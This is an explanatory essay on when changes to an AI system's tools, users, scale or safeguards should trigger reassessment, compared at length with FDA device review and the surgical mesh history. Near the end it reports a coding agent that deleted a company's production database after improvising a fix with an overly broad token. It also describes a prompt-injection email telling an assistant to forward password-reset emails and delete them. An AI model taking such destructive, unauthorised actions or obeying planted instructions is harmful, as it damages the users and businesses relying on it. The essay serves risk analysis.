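# When a change of use or deployment should trigger a new assessment of an AI system

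## What does it mean to reassess an AI system that has not been retrained?

A reassessment of an AI system is a new examination of its risks and safeguards, ranging from a few targeted tests to a full evaluation. The usual reason for one is a new model. But companies also change what an existing model can access, who uses it and how closely people monitor it, all without retraining it and sometimes long after the original tests. Medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. A device can need a new review because its maker wants to sell it for a new purpose, even if the device itself hasn't changed.

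The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes a blood test for Factor VII, a protein that helps blood to clot, in *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), its guidance for manufacturers. The test was originally used in patients with a known or suspected Factor VII deficiency, a rare genetic disorder. The proposed new use was to predict stroke in large numbers of adults without symptoms. The FDA did not accept the two uses as equivalent, partly because a result could now lead to invasive procedures.

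An office worker might use a chat model to draft letters. She reads each draft, corrects it and sends it herself, so a mistake takes her a few minutes to fix. Then her employer connects the same model, without altering it, to a web browser and her email account. It can now write to a client in her name before she has read the message. It also reads whatever strangers send her, which may include text meant to make it follow their instructions instead of hers. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

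In both cases the possible harm changed although the product did not. The parallel is imperfect, because the chat model gained ways of acting on the world, which a new label could not give a test kit. The blood test gained a purpose and a population, but it still only measures a protein.

### Models, systems and what surrounds them

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model responds well. The weights determine how the model responds to a given input, and they stay fixed once training ends. Further training changes them and so makes a different model, even if the company keeps selling it under the old name.

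People rarely use a model on its own. They use an AI system, which is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and interface. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a similar definition, counting certain prompts and retrieval databases (stores of documents from which software can add material to the model's input) as parts of the system alongside the weights. Two systems with identical weights can therefore be different systems.

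An affordance is something the deployment lets a model do or reach, such as running code, sending email or keeping memory between sessions. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, by which they mean the actions a system has authority to take. A system may be able to open a social media site and read the posts without having permission to publish any, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. A company can expand either without the other, and expanding a permission may only require ticking a box on a settings page.

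The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and manages its context, meaning the text the model can use at a given moment. When a model "sends an email", it produces text in an agreed format. The scaffold detects this request, passes it to a mail program and adds the outcome to the model's context. Because the scaffold carries out the actions, a company can give the model new ways to act without changing its weights. If the scaffold repeats this loop many times towards some goal, with little or no human approval of each step, the system is an agent.

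A deployment change, then, is any change in affordances, users, scale, supervision or safeguards that leaves the weights as they were.

Specialists use the word "capability" in two ways. For Stix and colleagues, a capability is what a system can do under ideal conditions, with ample resources and the best possible elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. By this definition, the office worker's model gained no capability when it got access to her email account, only the opportunity to use one it already had. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, and "affordances" as the system's components and design. By this definition, the model did gain a capability. A company that promised to reassess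 "whenever capabilities change" would therefore have to consider the email access under the second definition but could ignore it under the first. The first is more convenient when the weights stay fixed, because it separates what a model could do from what its deployment lets it do.

### Five kinds of deployment change

The most visible kind of change is to a system's tools and permissions. For example, a calendar assistant that could only read appointments might be allowed to send invitations. Granting one tool can also give a system access to others, whether or not the company intends it. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

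Another kind of change is in how much autonomy the system has and how long it runs. A programmer's AI assistant used to ask her before it ran each command. Now she gives it a list of bugs in the evening and looks at the results in the morning. Its tools are the same, but she can no longer stop a bad command before it runs, and an early mistake can affect the work it does later that night.

A company can also give the same system to different users. For example, it might offer a study aid for university students to ten-year-olds, who are less likely to notice when an answer is wrong. New users tend to use a system for new purposes, and the purpose can matter more than the setting. Stix and colleagues compare two military deployments, one that only scans and transliterates archive documents and one in active use in a targeting system. They regard only the second as high-stakes.

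An increase in scale is easy to overlook because the individual conversations don't change. Suppose a bank's assistant gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations. In a pilot with 100 conversations a day, the bank can expect one such answer about every 100 days, and may well finish the pilot without seeing any. With 500,000 conversations a day, it can expect 50 a day. Scale may also change the kind of harm, if many customers act on the same wrong advice at once.

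The remaining kind of change is removing or relaxing safeguards. For example, a publisher switches off a content filter because it keeps blocking scenes from crime novels. The publisher sees this as fixing a nuisance, but if the system was tested with the filter on, the test results are for a version the publisher no longer uses.

Real changes usually involve more than one kind of change. The office worker's employer added tools and, at the same time, ended her review of each letter. The stroke test would have reached different people and many more of them. If a rule had assessors examine each part of such a change separately, they could find every part tolerable and miss the combined effect.

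### Enough device regulation to follow the comparison

Most of the device rules relevant to this problem concern a notification called a 510(k). FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* explains that the maker compares its device with a predicate, a device already legally on the US market, and tries to show that the two are substantially equivalent, though not necessarily identical. The comparison covers intended use, design, materials, performance and several other characteristics. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale.

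Premarket approval, or PMA, is the stricter route. It applies to what the FDA calls Class III devices, which include those that sustain life and those that present a potential, unreasonable risk of illness or injury. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the application must contain valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, so resemblance to an existing product is not enough. A finding that a device is not substantially equivalent to its predicate, like the one on the stroke test, is expensive because it puts the device in Class III, where it generally needs premarket approval before anyone may sell it, unless the FDA reclassifies it.

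FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) distinguishes between a device's intended use and its indications for use, which people often confuse. The intended use is the general purpose of the device or its function, and it includes the indications for use. The indications for use describe the disease or condition the device will diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate, and the patients it is for. A maker can change the indications enough to need a new 510(k) without giving the device a new intended use.

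The regulation behind that guidance gives two grounds for a new notification: a change in the device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and a major change in its intended use. The second ground applies even if the maker has not altered the device. Similarly, the FDA considers a device that was legally on sale before May 28, 1976 to be new if its maker labels it for a new intended use. Such devices can otherwise generally stay on the market without a 510(k), provided that their makers have not significantly changed them and the FDA has not called for premarket approval.

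Applying this to AI requires deciding what counts as the device. If it is the model, adding a browser is a change of use, but if it is the whole AI system, adding a browser is a change of design, much like fitting a new component. The choice matters less than it might seem, since either kind of change can require a new notification under the FDA's regulation. The bigger difficulty is that a general chat model, unlike a blood test, has hardly any stated purpose to depart from, because its developer offers it for almost everything that people do with text.

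### Reassessment and monitoring

Monitoring means continuously observing a system through logs, complaints, error rates and automatic alarms for as long as it is in use. A reassessment begins at a definite point and ends with a decision that the change may go ahead, needs more safeguards first, or should not happen.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026, treats evaluation before sale and monitoring after sale as separate subjects, each with its own heading in the list of topics. It covers medical devices that rely on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and the agency is taking comments until October 19, 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*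 (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a manufacturer builds, as well as the manufacturer's own model. This would be useful when a supplier alters the foundation model's weights and the manufacturer has changed nothing in its own deployment.

A company needs both reassessment and monitoring, because neither can replace the other. Monitoring can't show how the office worker's model behaves with a browser until the model has used one. If the model then sends a confidential file to the wrong client, good monitoring will detect the error only after it has happened. A reassessment before the change could have prevented it, but only if the testers had thought of that case, and they won't think of every case. What the company learns from monitoring can also be a reason to reassess.

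Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing limits on deployment, affordances and permissions at specified intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. A company can schedule the regular reassessments in advance, but it usually can't tell whether the risk profile has changed without doing an assessment. It therefore also needs a trigger, which is a stated condition that requires a new assessment once it occurs.

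A reassessment also needs a baseline. The FDA asks device makers to compare each modified device with the version it last cleared, rather than the previous version, so a series of small changes can together require a new 510(k). The same approach would suit an AI system that gains a minor tool every few weeks.

The work a reassessment requires depends on why the old assessment is out of date. Sometimes the measurement no longer holds, as when testers ran a model without a browser and it now has one. Sometimes the measurement still holds but its significance has changed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a system's ability to classify things, which has a different significance in healthcare or criminal justice than in entertainment recommendations. A two per cent error rate matters little when the system suggests films, but it may be unacceptable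 in a hospital. Nobody has to run the test again to see that, but someone does have to consider what the old error rate means for the new patients.

This leaves two questions. The first is which deployment changes should trigger a new assessment. Reassessing after every change is unworkable for products that continually gain tools and users, and device law does not require it either. For many changes, the FDA expects a maker to record its reasoning and keep the file, without a new submission. The second question is when a deployment change matters more than a new model. If it rarely does, thorough testing of each model before release deals with most of the risk, and triggers for deployment changes are a refinement. But if deployment changes often matter more, a developer could test every new model carefully and still miss the change that causes harm.

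## When does a new use of a medical device need a new review?

Under federal regulations, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before selling a changed device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)). The first category includes significant changes in the device's design, material, energy source or manufacturing process.

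Because the safety ground covers any change that "could" have a significant effect, a manufacturer may have to file even if all its usual tests on the changed device find nothing wrong. In its 2017 guidance on the rule, the FDA tells companies that a change meant to make a device significantly safer will likely need a new 510(k) too, since a significant effect can be good or bad.

A company also cannot avoid filing by adding protection against a new risk. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, customers complain that a device heats fluid too slowly, so the manufacturer fits a stronger heater. The worst burn the device could cause without safeguards goes from tolerable to unacceptable. That increase alone requires a new 510(k), even if better safeguards bring the final risk back into the acceptable range.

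A manufacturer rarely has to settle whether a change of intended use is "major", because it will usually have to file on safety grounds anyway. The law firm Sidley, in a note on the 2017 guidance, argued that the FDA now applies the safety ground so broadly that it subsumes the intended-use ground. In the agency's view, most changes to the substance of the indications for use could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

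FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is a companion guidance that applies the same threshold to software. It treats every patch, bug fix or tweak as a design change, whatever the company calls it. A company that changes both the software and the label has to work through both documents, and will likely have to submit a new 510(k) if either one indicates that it should. If a medical device contained an AI assistant, giving the assistant a web browser would fall under the software guidance, and selling the device to patients instead of doctors would fall under the general one.

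### How the FDA sorts changes to a label

Flowchart A in the general guidance is a decision chart for labeling, which includes the label and any written material that comes with the device, such as the instructions. Each path ends either in a new 510(k) or in documentation, where the company writes down its reasons for not filing and keeps them. The guidance isn't binding, so "new 510(k)" here means that the company will likely need one.

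A company first checks whether it is changing the device's indications for use, which state the conditions and patients the device is for. If it is, it goes through five questions in order.

1. Is a single-use device becoming reusable? If so, the company will likely need a new 510(k), because the FDA has found that the risks and performance of a device can differ significantly once people reuse it.
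2. Is a prescription device going on sale over the counter? This also points to a new 510(k). Instructions that are good enough for a nurse may not be good enough for someone at home.
3. Is the company only changing the device's name or making the text easier to read? Then it can document the change, provided that the new wording is consistent with the cleared use.
4. Does the change describe a new disease, condition or patient population? If so, a new 510(k) is likely.
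5. Does a risk-based assessment find any new risks, or any existing risks that have changed significantly? This catches whatever the other questions haven't settled.

A company has to go through the same five questions if a change could affect the directions for use, even if it leaves the indications alone and puts the new use only in the instructions. The FDA gives the example of a surgical laser for breaking up stones in the urinary tract. If the manufacturer adds instructions for removing soft tissue, it needs a new 510(k), even though the indications statement hasn't changed. If it just explains the existing settings for breaking up stones in more detail, it only has to document the change.

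A new patient population can also be easy to miss. Suppose a manufacturer changes a device's instructions from use when symptoms occur to use once a day, with or without symptoms. A device that was used to treat sick people is now used to prevent illness in healthy ones. To judge whether a population is new, the FDA has companies compare the two groups' demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and potential for complications. A difference in any of these would likely require a new 510(k).

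The risk-based assessment is the part of the chart that resembles AI deployment most closely. Much of it concerns how, where and by whom people use the device:

- **User and environment.** Moving a device from the operating theatre to the recovery room may change little, because professionals supervise both. Moving it from a hospital to a home or an ambulance is more likely to need review, since there is less supervision or the conditions are rougher.
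- **Frequency and duration.** The FDA wants companies to consider changes in how often or how long people use a device, including a switch between periodic and continuous monitoring.
- **Compatibility.** An infusion pump might start taking inputs from a blood pressure monitor that the cleared 510(k) did not describe. If a company claims compatibility with a type of device it has never named before, it will likely have to file.
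- **Part of the body.** Using plates and screws on a different long bone may not matter much, but using them on the skull instead of a limb probably does.

Making a medical device compatible with another device is the closest equivalent to connecting an AI model to a new tool. The FDA also considers how critical the other device is to the whole system, so a pump that only displays a monitor's blood pressure readings would raise less concern than one that uses them to set the dose.

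For each hazard, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. A new hazard suggests a new 510(k) is needed, unless the risk is negligible or was acceptable even before safeguards. So does a change that moves an existing risk to a different category of acceptability. Companies may leave out hypothetical risks without scientific evidence. This keeps the assessment manageable, but it works only if someone has gathered evidence about the new use.

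A new use can also require a new review because the device may be less effective. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer adds an indication for severe wrinkles on the chest to a device for mild to moderate wrinkles around the eyes. The device is no more dangerous there, but it may work much less well, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k). Hunt and Mullen (2017), in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, take this to mean that any new indication requiring new effectiveness data will need a new 510(k).

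Under the chart, narrowing a device's use is less likely to require a new review than widening it. Making a reusable device single-use, restricting an over-the-counter device to prescription use, or dropping one of three cleared indications will likely need only documentation. The original review already covered the risks of the wider use, which include those of the narrower one.

Contraindications, which are stated reasons not to use a device on certain patients, are an exception. Adding one narrows the use but still calls for a 510(k). The FDA lets the manufacturer warn users immediately, without waiting for clearance, when public health requires it. Removing a contraindication widens the use, and the manufacturer usually has to file first.

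A more specific claim about a device may create a very different use, even though it looks like a narrower one. For example, a claim that an ultrasound scanner can image soft tissue already covers breast lesions, which are all soft tissue. But using the scanner to help a doctor decide whether a lump is cancer is far more consequential. The FDA counts such changes among the most difficult to assess.

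### A new 510(k) or a new kind of use

A company that has to file a new 510(k) may still get it cleared without much difficulty. The filing only means that the FDA will review whether the device, with its new use, is still substantially equivalent to its predicate. If the new use amounts to a different intended use, the device is not substantially equivalent and goes into Class III.

People often confuse deciding whether a change needs a new review with deciding whether the device is still the same kind of product, but the two decisions have very different consequences. Many ordinary changes are enough to require a new review, while the threshold for calling the device a different kind of product is much higher. A company could easily need a new review for a device that is still the same kind of product.

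The FDA's 1998 guidance on general and specific uses, the source of the blood test for Factor VII, deals with the second decision. Congress had asked for it after a Senate committee complained that the agency's decisions followed no consistent pattern. The guidance has seven criteria, which in plain words are:

1. **Risk.** Does the specific use bring risks that the general use doesn't normally have?
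2. **Public health impact.** Would it affect public health significantly more than the general use does, for instance because it reaches a different group of people?
3. **Knowledge base.** Is there evidence that doctors already understand the specific use as part of the general one?
4. **Endpoints.** Can the measurements that showed the device works for the general use also show that it works for the specific one?
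5. **Tool or treatment.** Does the device help a doctor to do something, as a scalpel does, or is it the treatment itself?
6. **Adjunctive therapy.** Does the specific use require another product that the general use doesn't routinely need?
7. **Design changes.** Has the company altered the device for the specific use in ways that make it less suitable for the others?

The FDA declined to turn these into a score or a bright-line rule, saying reviewers need room to consider public health. This makes the outcome harder to predict, so the examples in the guidance are important.

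### The criteria at work

The Factor VII test failed the first three criteria. The FDA cited the risk of invasive follow-up, the much larger population, and a lack of evidence. The published literature contained little about using the test to predict stroke, and there was no clinical information from other sources.

A test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium associated with stomach ulcers, was generally used in patients with known or suspected peptic ulcers, and the manufacturer wanted to name children with ulcers specifically. The FDA found the two uses substantially equivalent. It had no evidence that the risks would differ substantially in children, and much was already known about the test in different age groups. Both manufacturers named a new group of patients, but only the stroke test's new use also changed what doctors would do with the result.

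The FDA also came to opposite conclusions about two claims for ultrasound scanners. It accepted the claim that a soft-tissue scanner could pick out small structures such as tendons and nerves, because this only described the finer detail that better technology made visible. It did not accept the claim that a scanner could help tell benign breast lesions from malignant ones. A false negative might lead a woman to postpone a biopsy she needed, and any change in how doctors handle suspicious lumps could affect many women.

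The 1998 guidance ranks diagnostic uses from general to specific: measuring something, such as a heart rate; naming a population or a part of the body; naming a clinical purpose, such as screening; and naming an effect on patients' health, such as fewer deaths. Advising for or against a biopsy is a much larger step on this scale than picking out tendons.

In both of the refused diagnostic cases, the FDA was concerned about the decisions that would follow from the measurement. It did not argue that the device would measure less accurately in its new role. Similarly, an AI model's error rate on a test may stay the same while its answers start to determine something more important.

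Suction devices for body contouring illustrate the tool-or-treatment criterion. Surgeons had long used powered suction to clear fluid and tissue during operations. When manufacturers wanted to sell new versions for removing fat, the FDA treated this as a new intended use requiring premarket approval. Suction was now the purpose of the surgery rather than an aid to it. No controlled trial had tested the result, although large numbers of healthy people might want the procedure. Removing a lot of fat also raised new questions, such as whether it would change metabolism or leave skin permanently sagging.

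The FDA's decisions on lasers show how endpoints affect whether a new use needs a new review. The FDA accepted wrinkle removal as equivalent to skin resurfacing, because both aim to restore the skin and doctors can judge them in much the same way. It did not accept correcting short-sightedness as equivalent to cutting soft tissue, because a clean cut does not show whether a patient will see better afterwards, and the new use could damage the eyesight of people who had only needed glasses.

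A large effect on public health doesn't always count against equivalence. The FDA accepted condoms for preventing sexually transmitted disease as a predicate for condoms labeled to prevent transmission of HIV, a virus unknown when the general label was written. Although there was little data on their effectiveness against HIV, condoms had an established safety record, worked in exactly the same way against HIV, and had a very large potential benefit. Requiring premarket approval for every new disease would have been the wrong rule in this case.

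The FDA refuses less often than these examples suggest. It chose them to illustrate a range of situations, and it reports clearing the vast majority of 510(k)s for specific uses. Most new uses that come to the agency therefore stay on the lighter route.

### Intended by whom?

All of this depends on the device's intended use. The general definition, in 21 CFR 801.4, is based on the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labeling. "Objective" means that regulators can infer the intent from evidence and don't have to accept the company's own account. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, what sales staff tell doctors, the device's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

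A design change alone can be enough to show that a device's use has changed. In one of the FDA's 2017 examples, a manufacturer makes a urinary catheter so narrow that it no longer works in adults but would suit children. The label is unchanged and doesn't mention children. The manufacturer still needs a new 510(k), because the device has in effect gone from adult to pediatric use.

The FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002) directs reviewers to judge a device's intended use by the labeling the company proposes, and to infer it from other information only in rare cases. The agency may consider more evidence when deciding whether a company has made a major change to the use of a device already on sale. If a company's label proposes a modest use, the FDA therefore reviews that use. If the company's sales staff then promote a more ambitious use, the FDA can treat this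 as a change it has not reviewed.

Doctors may generally use a legally marketed device in ways its label doesn't mention. This is called off-label use, and American law largely leaves it to their medical judgment. Under 21 CFR 801.4, as amended in 2021, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use its device off-label is not enough by itself to show that the manufacturer intends that use. So a new use can become common without anyone having to file for a new review.

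While reviewing a 510(k), the FDA may conclude that people are reasonably likely to use the device for something the label doesn't mention, and that this could cause harm. The manufacturer then has a chance to change the design. Otherwise, the FDA can clear the device on condition that the label includes a limitation on the off-label use. The manufacturer needs another 510(k) before it can remove or alter that limitation. But a surgeon who disagrees with the limitation can still ignore it.

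An AI developer may learn from its logs that people have started asking a chat model for medical advice, even though the developer never advertised it for that purpose. A rule based only on what the developer intends could miss this change, no matter how many people use the model this way.

### Surgical mesh: from hernias to prolapse

Surgical mesh is a good test of the device rule because surgeons used much the same product for one purpose after another. Surgeons implant this metal or polymer screen to reinforce weak tissue. FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) traces its use to the 1950s, when surgeons began repairing abdominal hernias with it. In the 1970s, gynecologists started using hernia mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, in which weakened tissue lets organs such as the bladder, uterus or rectum bulge into the vagina.

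At first, surgeons placed the mesh through the abdomen. In the 1990s, they also began placing it through the vagina and using mesh to treat stress urinary incontinence (leakage of urine during physical activity). They cut the sheets to the shape they needed. These uses were off-label at first, and manufacturers then developed products to meet the demand. The FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for incontinence in 1996 and the first specifically for prolapse in 2002. Within a few years, companies were selling kits for vaginal prolapse repair that included the tools for inserting the mesh.

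The products went through 510(k) review. Companies used laboratory or animal tests to show that the mesh met its engineering specifications and that the body would tolerate the material. The FDA typically cleared mesh for prolapse or incontinence without using clinical data.

When manufacturers wanted to sell mesh for prolapse, the trigger worked. They filed, and the FDA reviewed the new use. But a review based on strength and materials could not show whether women were better off with the mesh than without it. The agency's own 1998 criteria might have led it to ask for more, because prolapse is a different condition from a hernia, very many women have it, and a strength test can't measure relief from symptoms. Then again, doctors did know something about mesh in this part of the body, because surgeons had reported high success rates in the 1980s for prolapse repair through the abdomen, though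 they knew much less about placing it through the vagina.

In 2010, about 300,000 American women had surgery for prolapse. Surgeons used mesh in roughly a third of these operations and placed it through the vagina in three quarters of those, or about 75,000 women.

The FDA warned doctors and patients about complications from mesh in October 2008, describing them as rare. It withdrew that description in July 2011. Between 2008 and 2010, it had received 2,874 reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions involving mesh for prolapse or incontinence. Prolapse accounted for 1,503 of them, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. Such reports can't establish how common a problem is, and the FDA acknowledged that wider use, new products or its own warning might explain some of the increase.

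The published studies were more informative. The agency cited a review of 110 studies with 11,785 women, in which about 10 per cent of those who had mesh placed through the vagina for prolapse had erosion within a year, meaning that the mesh wore through the vaginal wall. More than half of the women with erosion from non-absorbable synthetic mesh needed surgery to remove the mesh, and some needed two or three further operations. Some women's pain continued even after surgeons removed the mesh.

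Erosion was less common in the other uses. When surgeons placed mesh through the abdomen for prolapse, the median rate was 4 per cent within 23 months. For incontinence slings, the FDA's history of its work on mesh gives an average of about 2 per cent at one year. The studies differed in their patients, products and length of follow-up, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the gaps between the rates are large enough to suggest that the purpose of the mesh and how surgeons placed it greatly affected the risk of erosion.

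The FDA found no conclusive evidence that vaginal mesh improved clinical outcomes more than repair with the patient's own tissue, although mesh often restored the anatomy, particularly at the front wall of the vagina. Quality of life improved about equally with either operation.

### Taking the use off the market

In September 2011, an advisory panel recommended moving mesh for vaginal prolapse repair from Class II (low to moderate risk) to Class III. It recommended keeping mesh for incontinence and for abdominal prolapse repair in Class II. In January 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to study their products, and by February 2013 it had issued 95 such orders to 34 manufacturers of prolapse mesh.

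The change of class took until January 2016. In *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016), the FDA concluded that the ordinary controls on Class II devices could not give reasonable assurance that this use was safe and effective. Of the roughly 200 comments it received, around 50 asked for a ban, recall or suspension of all surgical mesh, and about as many asked it to reclassify mesh for other uses, such as incontinence and hernias. The FDA refused the first request because it did not think the evidence for vaginal prolapse repair met the legal standard for a ban or a mandatory recall, and because it saw a possible benefit for some women with severe or recurrent prolapse. It refused the second because the other uses were outside the scope of the order.

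A companion order, FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016), required premarket approval for the reclassified mesh, and manufacturers had until July 5, 2018 to apply. A week later, the FDA told the only company still selling mesh for the back wall of the vagina to stop selling it.

In February 2019, another panel advised that vaginal mesh should have to work better than repair without mesh at 36 months and be comparably safe. None of the three remaining products satisfied the FDA, and on April 16, 2019, it ordered their manufacturers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to immediately stop selling them for vaginal prolapse repair. The order came about 17 years after the first clearance for prolapse and more than ten years after the first warning. FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants* still lists no approved mesh on the US market for this use.

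The FDA ordered transvaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse off the market but left other uses of mesh alone, so surgeons could still place it through the abdomen. "The mesh itself is not defective," wrote the president of a society of gynecologic surgeons in Cleveland Clinic's *FDA Recalls Transvaginal Mesh for Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse*. She was concerned that some news reports had missed this distinction. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, explained the decision in *FDA Orders Withdrawal Of Transvaginal Surgical Mesh From Market*, published by AORN, an association of operating-room nurses. He said the agency needed evidence that the mesh worked better than surgery without it, and the applications did not provide that evidence.

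The FDA had required both companies to continue following the patients already in their trials, and it published the results in 2021 and 2022. At 36 months, repair with mesh and repair without it were similarly effective and safe. The agency did not change its position, because mesh brings additional risks such as erosion and the trials had shown no advantage to outweigh them. The evidence shows that surgeons implanted mesh in a very large number of women before anyone had established that it was worth the added risk, though it doesn't show that women with these particular products did worse overall.

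Doctors and patient advocates blamed the regulator for different things. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Be Selective When Using Surgical Mesh Transvaginally* reports that the American Urogynecologic Society considered the approval process too lenient and wanted better and longer randomized trials before sale. In *Banning sales of surgical mesh*, the consumer group Public Citizen objected that mesh stayed on the market, and continued to injure women, while manufacturers gathered their evidence. An AI company that reassesses a system already in use would have to settle both the standard for the first review and what happens to the system during the second.

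### The manufacturer decides first

For most changes, the FDA is involved only if the manufacturer chooses to involve it. The manufacturer assesses the risk, works through the flowcharts and decides whether to file. If it decides not to, an FDA investigator can ask to see its reasoning. Hunt and Mullen warn that a completed flowchart or a list of yes-or-no answers won't be enough, because the FDA expects manufacturers to explain each answer. They also suspect that the more than 40 worked examples in the guidance leave manufacturers less freedom than the flowcharts seem to allow.

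The FDA defends the arrangement by pointing to its quality rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Whether or not a change needs a new 510(k), manufacturers have to review it, check that the device still meets its specifications and keep records. The FDA believes this gives reasonable assurance of safety for many changes. If every change needed a new 510(k), the agency would also have to review the small changes that companies constantly make, such as new packaging and clearer instructions, which would leave it less time to review new uses. For some changes, a manufacturer can get the FDA's agreement in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

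The main objection to letting the company decide whether to file is that it has an interest in the answer. If it files, it can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it, but if it only documents the change, it can usually go ahead at once. The words "major" and "significant" leave room for this interest to affect the decision, and the FDA admits that manufacturers sometimes interpret them differently from the agency. When a company wrongly decides not to file, the FDA may not find out until an inspection or an injury.

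The FDA tried to update its guidance in 2011. According to Sidley, industry claimed that the new version would exponentially increase the number of 510(k)s, and Congress withdrew it by law in 2012. The 2017 guidance, which industry received better, stays much closer to the 1997 version. If industry's prediction was right, manufacturers were already deciding on their own not to submit a very large number of changes that the FDA would have wanted to review. A defender could say that this spared everyone a lot of pointless paperwork, though a critic could reply that nobody outside the companies could know whether it was pointless.

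The mesh manufacturers did ask the FDA to review their products for prolapse, and the FDA cleared them. The case is therefore much stronger evidence against a review that requires too little than against letting companies decide when to request one.

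## How can the same model become riskier when its deployment changes?

Like surgical mesh, an AI model can cause more harm in one use than in another, even when its weights stay the same. Its risk can change in more ways than mesh's can, because deployment determines what the model can read and do as well as what people use it for.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, another Apollo Research report, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do if it had whatever affordances it needed. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus anything else it could do by using its current affordances to get more.

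One of their examples is adding two six-digit numbers, which GPT-4 might have got wrong unaided. Suppose a company deploys such a model in three ways without changing its weights. In a plain chat window, correct addition is only an absolute capability, because the model would need a tool it doesn't have. If the company adds a web browser, addition becomes reachable, because the model can go to a calculator site. If the company connects a calculator directly, addition becomes contextual.

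Suppose the task is finding out where a particular person lives, instead of doing a sum. A tester who tried the chat window might correctly report that the model couldn't do it, but the report would stop being true when the company added the browser. Reachable capabilities are the hardest to test, because the tester has to work out where each affordance might lead. Sharkey and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a very capable system has access only to a terminal and uses it to persuade its researchers to give it internet access.

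Even absolute capabilities can change while the weights stay fixed. A model can learn from text in its context, so a company may give it new skills by putting the manual for a hacking program into its standing instructions. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want new audits when a developer changes a retrieval database, and they recommend auditing every proposed change in affordances, which is a much broader trigger than the FDA's.

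### Four factors in expected harm

A simple expression shows where a deployment change affects risk:

expected harm = number of uses × chance that a use involves a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × severity of the harm

An "attempt" here can be an attack, such as a scammer's request or an instruction hidden in an email, or an accident, such as a mistake by the model. It succeeds if nothing stops it before it does harm.

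Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 emails a month. One in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, one in 100 of those instructions works, and each success costs the company $20,000. The company can expect to lose $2,000 a month. If a new deployment doubles one of these factors, the expected loss doubles, but if it doubles three, the loss rises eightfold, to $16,000. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Anyone using the expression would also have to calculate it separately for each kind of harm. Even without exact figures, it helps show how a change affects the expected loss.

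### Tools and actions

A tool can let a model carry out a step it could not do alone. Suppose a scammer asks a chat model to write an email that impersonates a company's supplier and gives new bank details, and the model's safeguards miss the request. The email is fluent but generic, because the model has no information about who supplies the company or who pays its bills. With web search, the same model can find the supplier in a press release and the finance manager on a networking site. This makes the scam more likely to succeed. It may also lead to more attempts, since research that used to take an afternoon now takes a few minutes.

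Other tools turn the model's output into action. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which draws on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

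Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that had a problem with its credentials while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes. The agent attempted its own fix, using an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad control over the company's cloud storage. One command deleted a storage volume. The cloud provider did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The most recent restore point was months old.

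A chat model with the same weights could have made the same bad guess, but a programmer would have had to run the command before anything happened. Connecting the model to live systems made the mistake more likely to take effect, and the broad token and badly placed backups made its effects more severe.

### Strangers' text and missing checks

When a system starts reading material from strangers, the strangers can give it instructions. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a language model receives everything as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell its user's instructions from those in a document it is reading. In his example, an attacker emails someone's assistant and claims that its owner wants it to forward his password reset emails to the attacker and then delete them. If the assistant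 complies, the attacker can take over the owner's accounts, and the owner never sees the emails that would have warned him.

This mainly raises the chance of a harmful attempt. An attacker had to go through the office worker when only she could write to her model, but once the model reads her inbox, anyone with her email address can try to attack it directly.

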